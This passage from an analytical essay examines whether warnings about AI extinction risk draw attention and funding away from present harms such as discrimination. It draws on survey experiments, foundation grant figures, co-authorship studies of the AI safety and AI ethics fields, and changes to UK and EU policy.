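| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
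|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because testing many hypotheses makes a chance finding more likely. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first change in the table is statistically significant, and it is an increase.

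The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment only just misses that standard. If the fall is real, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms mattered slightly less. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. From its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, we calculate a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because half of the participants in the second experiment were British, or because each rated only one example of each kind of risk instead of all of them.

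Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured opinions soon after a single reading, and years of such coverage could have a different effect.

A rating scale also lets participants rate their worry about both extinction and bias at nine out of ten, whereas a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the ratings.

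Critics mostly worry about foundations, newspapers and legislatures, which the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulation are affected. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

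Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news item that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Where the money went

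The available funding figures are incomplete and mostly old. Loi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They argue that ideas popular with technology companies receive outsized resources because research on distant risks doesn't threaten those companies' profits.

Foundations that fund work on present harms continued to do so after warnings about extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023. In three cases, either the Ford Foundation or the MacArthur Foundation, which both fund such work, gave money to the same organisation in 2021 and again in 2023. The following amounts are each grant divided by the number of years it covers.

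| Funder | Recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford | Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. Three examples from two foundations also can't represent a whole field, and the grants end in 2023, too early to show a slower shift.

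Comparing total funding would not show whether one cause took money from the other either. Open Philanthropy also funded work on global health and farm animals, so its $336 million might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than audits of lending software. A researcher would need to find funders who switched from bias to extinction, or who say they would otherwise have funded work on bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list how funding affects relations between the two fields as an open question.

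### Two research communities that rarely meet

Two recent studies found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 for work on safety or ethics, using lists of keywords and then a language model. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of co-author links were between people in the same field.

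Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within their own camp. Both are lower than the overall figure of 83.1 percent because a link between the camps counts against each camp but only once in the total. Based on these figures, about half of all links would stay within a camp if researchers chose co-authors without regard to camp, compared with the actual 83.1 percent.

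The three percentages are almost exactly consistent with each other if every author counted belongs to one camp or the other. Yet 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the calculation seems to have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. The method also creates part of the separation. The researchers labelled authors by the content of their papers, so writing a safety paper together makes two people both look more like safety researchers.

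Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. Their results table counts authors instead, and shows that the best-connected 5 percent are on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two camps. When the researchers assigned the camps at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few well-connected people therefore connect most of this network, however it is divided into groups.

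Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and from 1 to 4 on how far it combined ideas from both. They classed papers with low scores on both measures as "disengaged". Of the papers with a full text, 95.4 percent fell into this group and 163 did not.

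To check the model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check because the model's explanations had influenced the researchers' scores.

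The word "disengaged" is also stronger than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a paper receives the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. A researcher writing about how to estimate a loan model's false-positive rate has no particular reason to mention extinction, and leaving it out isn't hostile. Open attempts to discredit the other field appeared in just 32 papers (0.9 percent), and were more common in ethics papers (1.48 percent) than in safety papers (0.34 percent).

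Neither study shows that the separation reduces either field's funding or attention. Co-author links can't show whether two groups that never write papers together compete for the same grants or have different funders. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the separation may lead one field to rediscover methods the other already has, and that problems involving both may be neglected.

### Whether certain harms should come first

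If warnings about extinction do take money from work on bias, whether that is a mistake depends on how likely extinction is and what the money can achieve. The size of a harm is a reason to act on it, as is its certainty. Few towns would close the fire station to buy cough medicine, even though people are certain to catch colds this winter and a town may go years without a serious fire.

Loi and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning has no limit once trillions of future lives count. They also argue that a larger benefit to others can't simply outweigh a person's right not to suffer discrimination.

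This is a good objection to letting expected-value calculations decide everything. It has less force against someone who counts only people alive today. Respect for rights also doesn't require a government to ignore a threat to everyone's life. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, critics from a different tradition say that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk overlooks suffering already happening in poorer ones, though they don't think existential risks should be downplayed entirely. The same article reports that the House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them, but accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

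Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against existential threats. They admit that their criticism of how such risks are weighed needs more research. If they are right about this route to catastrophe, some work on discrimination would also help prevent extinction, and the two causes would compete less than people who make the distraction argument assume.

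### Public bodies that gave discrimination less room

A public body has a limited remit, so it may have to leave out one harm to concentrate on another. In Britain, the EU and an international survey of AI risks, coverage of discrimination has recently been reduced or dropped, while loss of control is still covered.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the announcement said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with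 the Home Office, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had always focused on security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. In LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that the government had previously committed to tackling a wider range of harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Regulators can still enforce British equality and data protection law against a biased lender, but that is different from testing the most advanced models before release.

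Concern about extinction was at most part of the reason for this change. According to a government statement to Parliament later that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the institute's work still included risks from "the models themselves". But the new priorities were mainly crime and national security. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn towards using AI in defence. Kyle also presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

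The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final code, published that July, requires developers of the most capable models to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they may still have to assess discrimination even though it is no longer named.

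The AI Act offers a reason for treating discrimination differently, because it defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't require those capabilities, since a lender can discriminate with a list of two postcodes. But if thousands of banks relied on one biased model, the harm would be systemic in the ordinary sense. Other parts of the Act cover software that assesses creditworthiness, but their main duties have yet to take effect. Until then, an applicant would have to rely on older laws such as the Racial Equality Directive.

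The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a section on bias. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, does not, because it concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable AI systems. It still covers loss of control, along with less extreme problems such as job losses. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially useful where the evidence is uncertain, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The panel's brief is broad enough to include discrimination, but it may not give the subject as much room. On this reasoning, the greater certainty about bias was a reason to leave it out, whereas critics cite the certainty of present harms as a reason to put them first.
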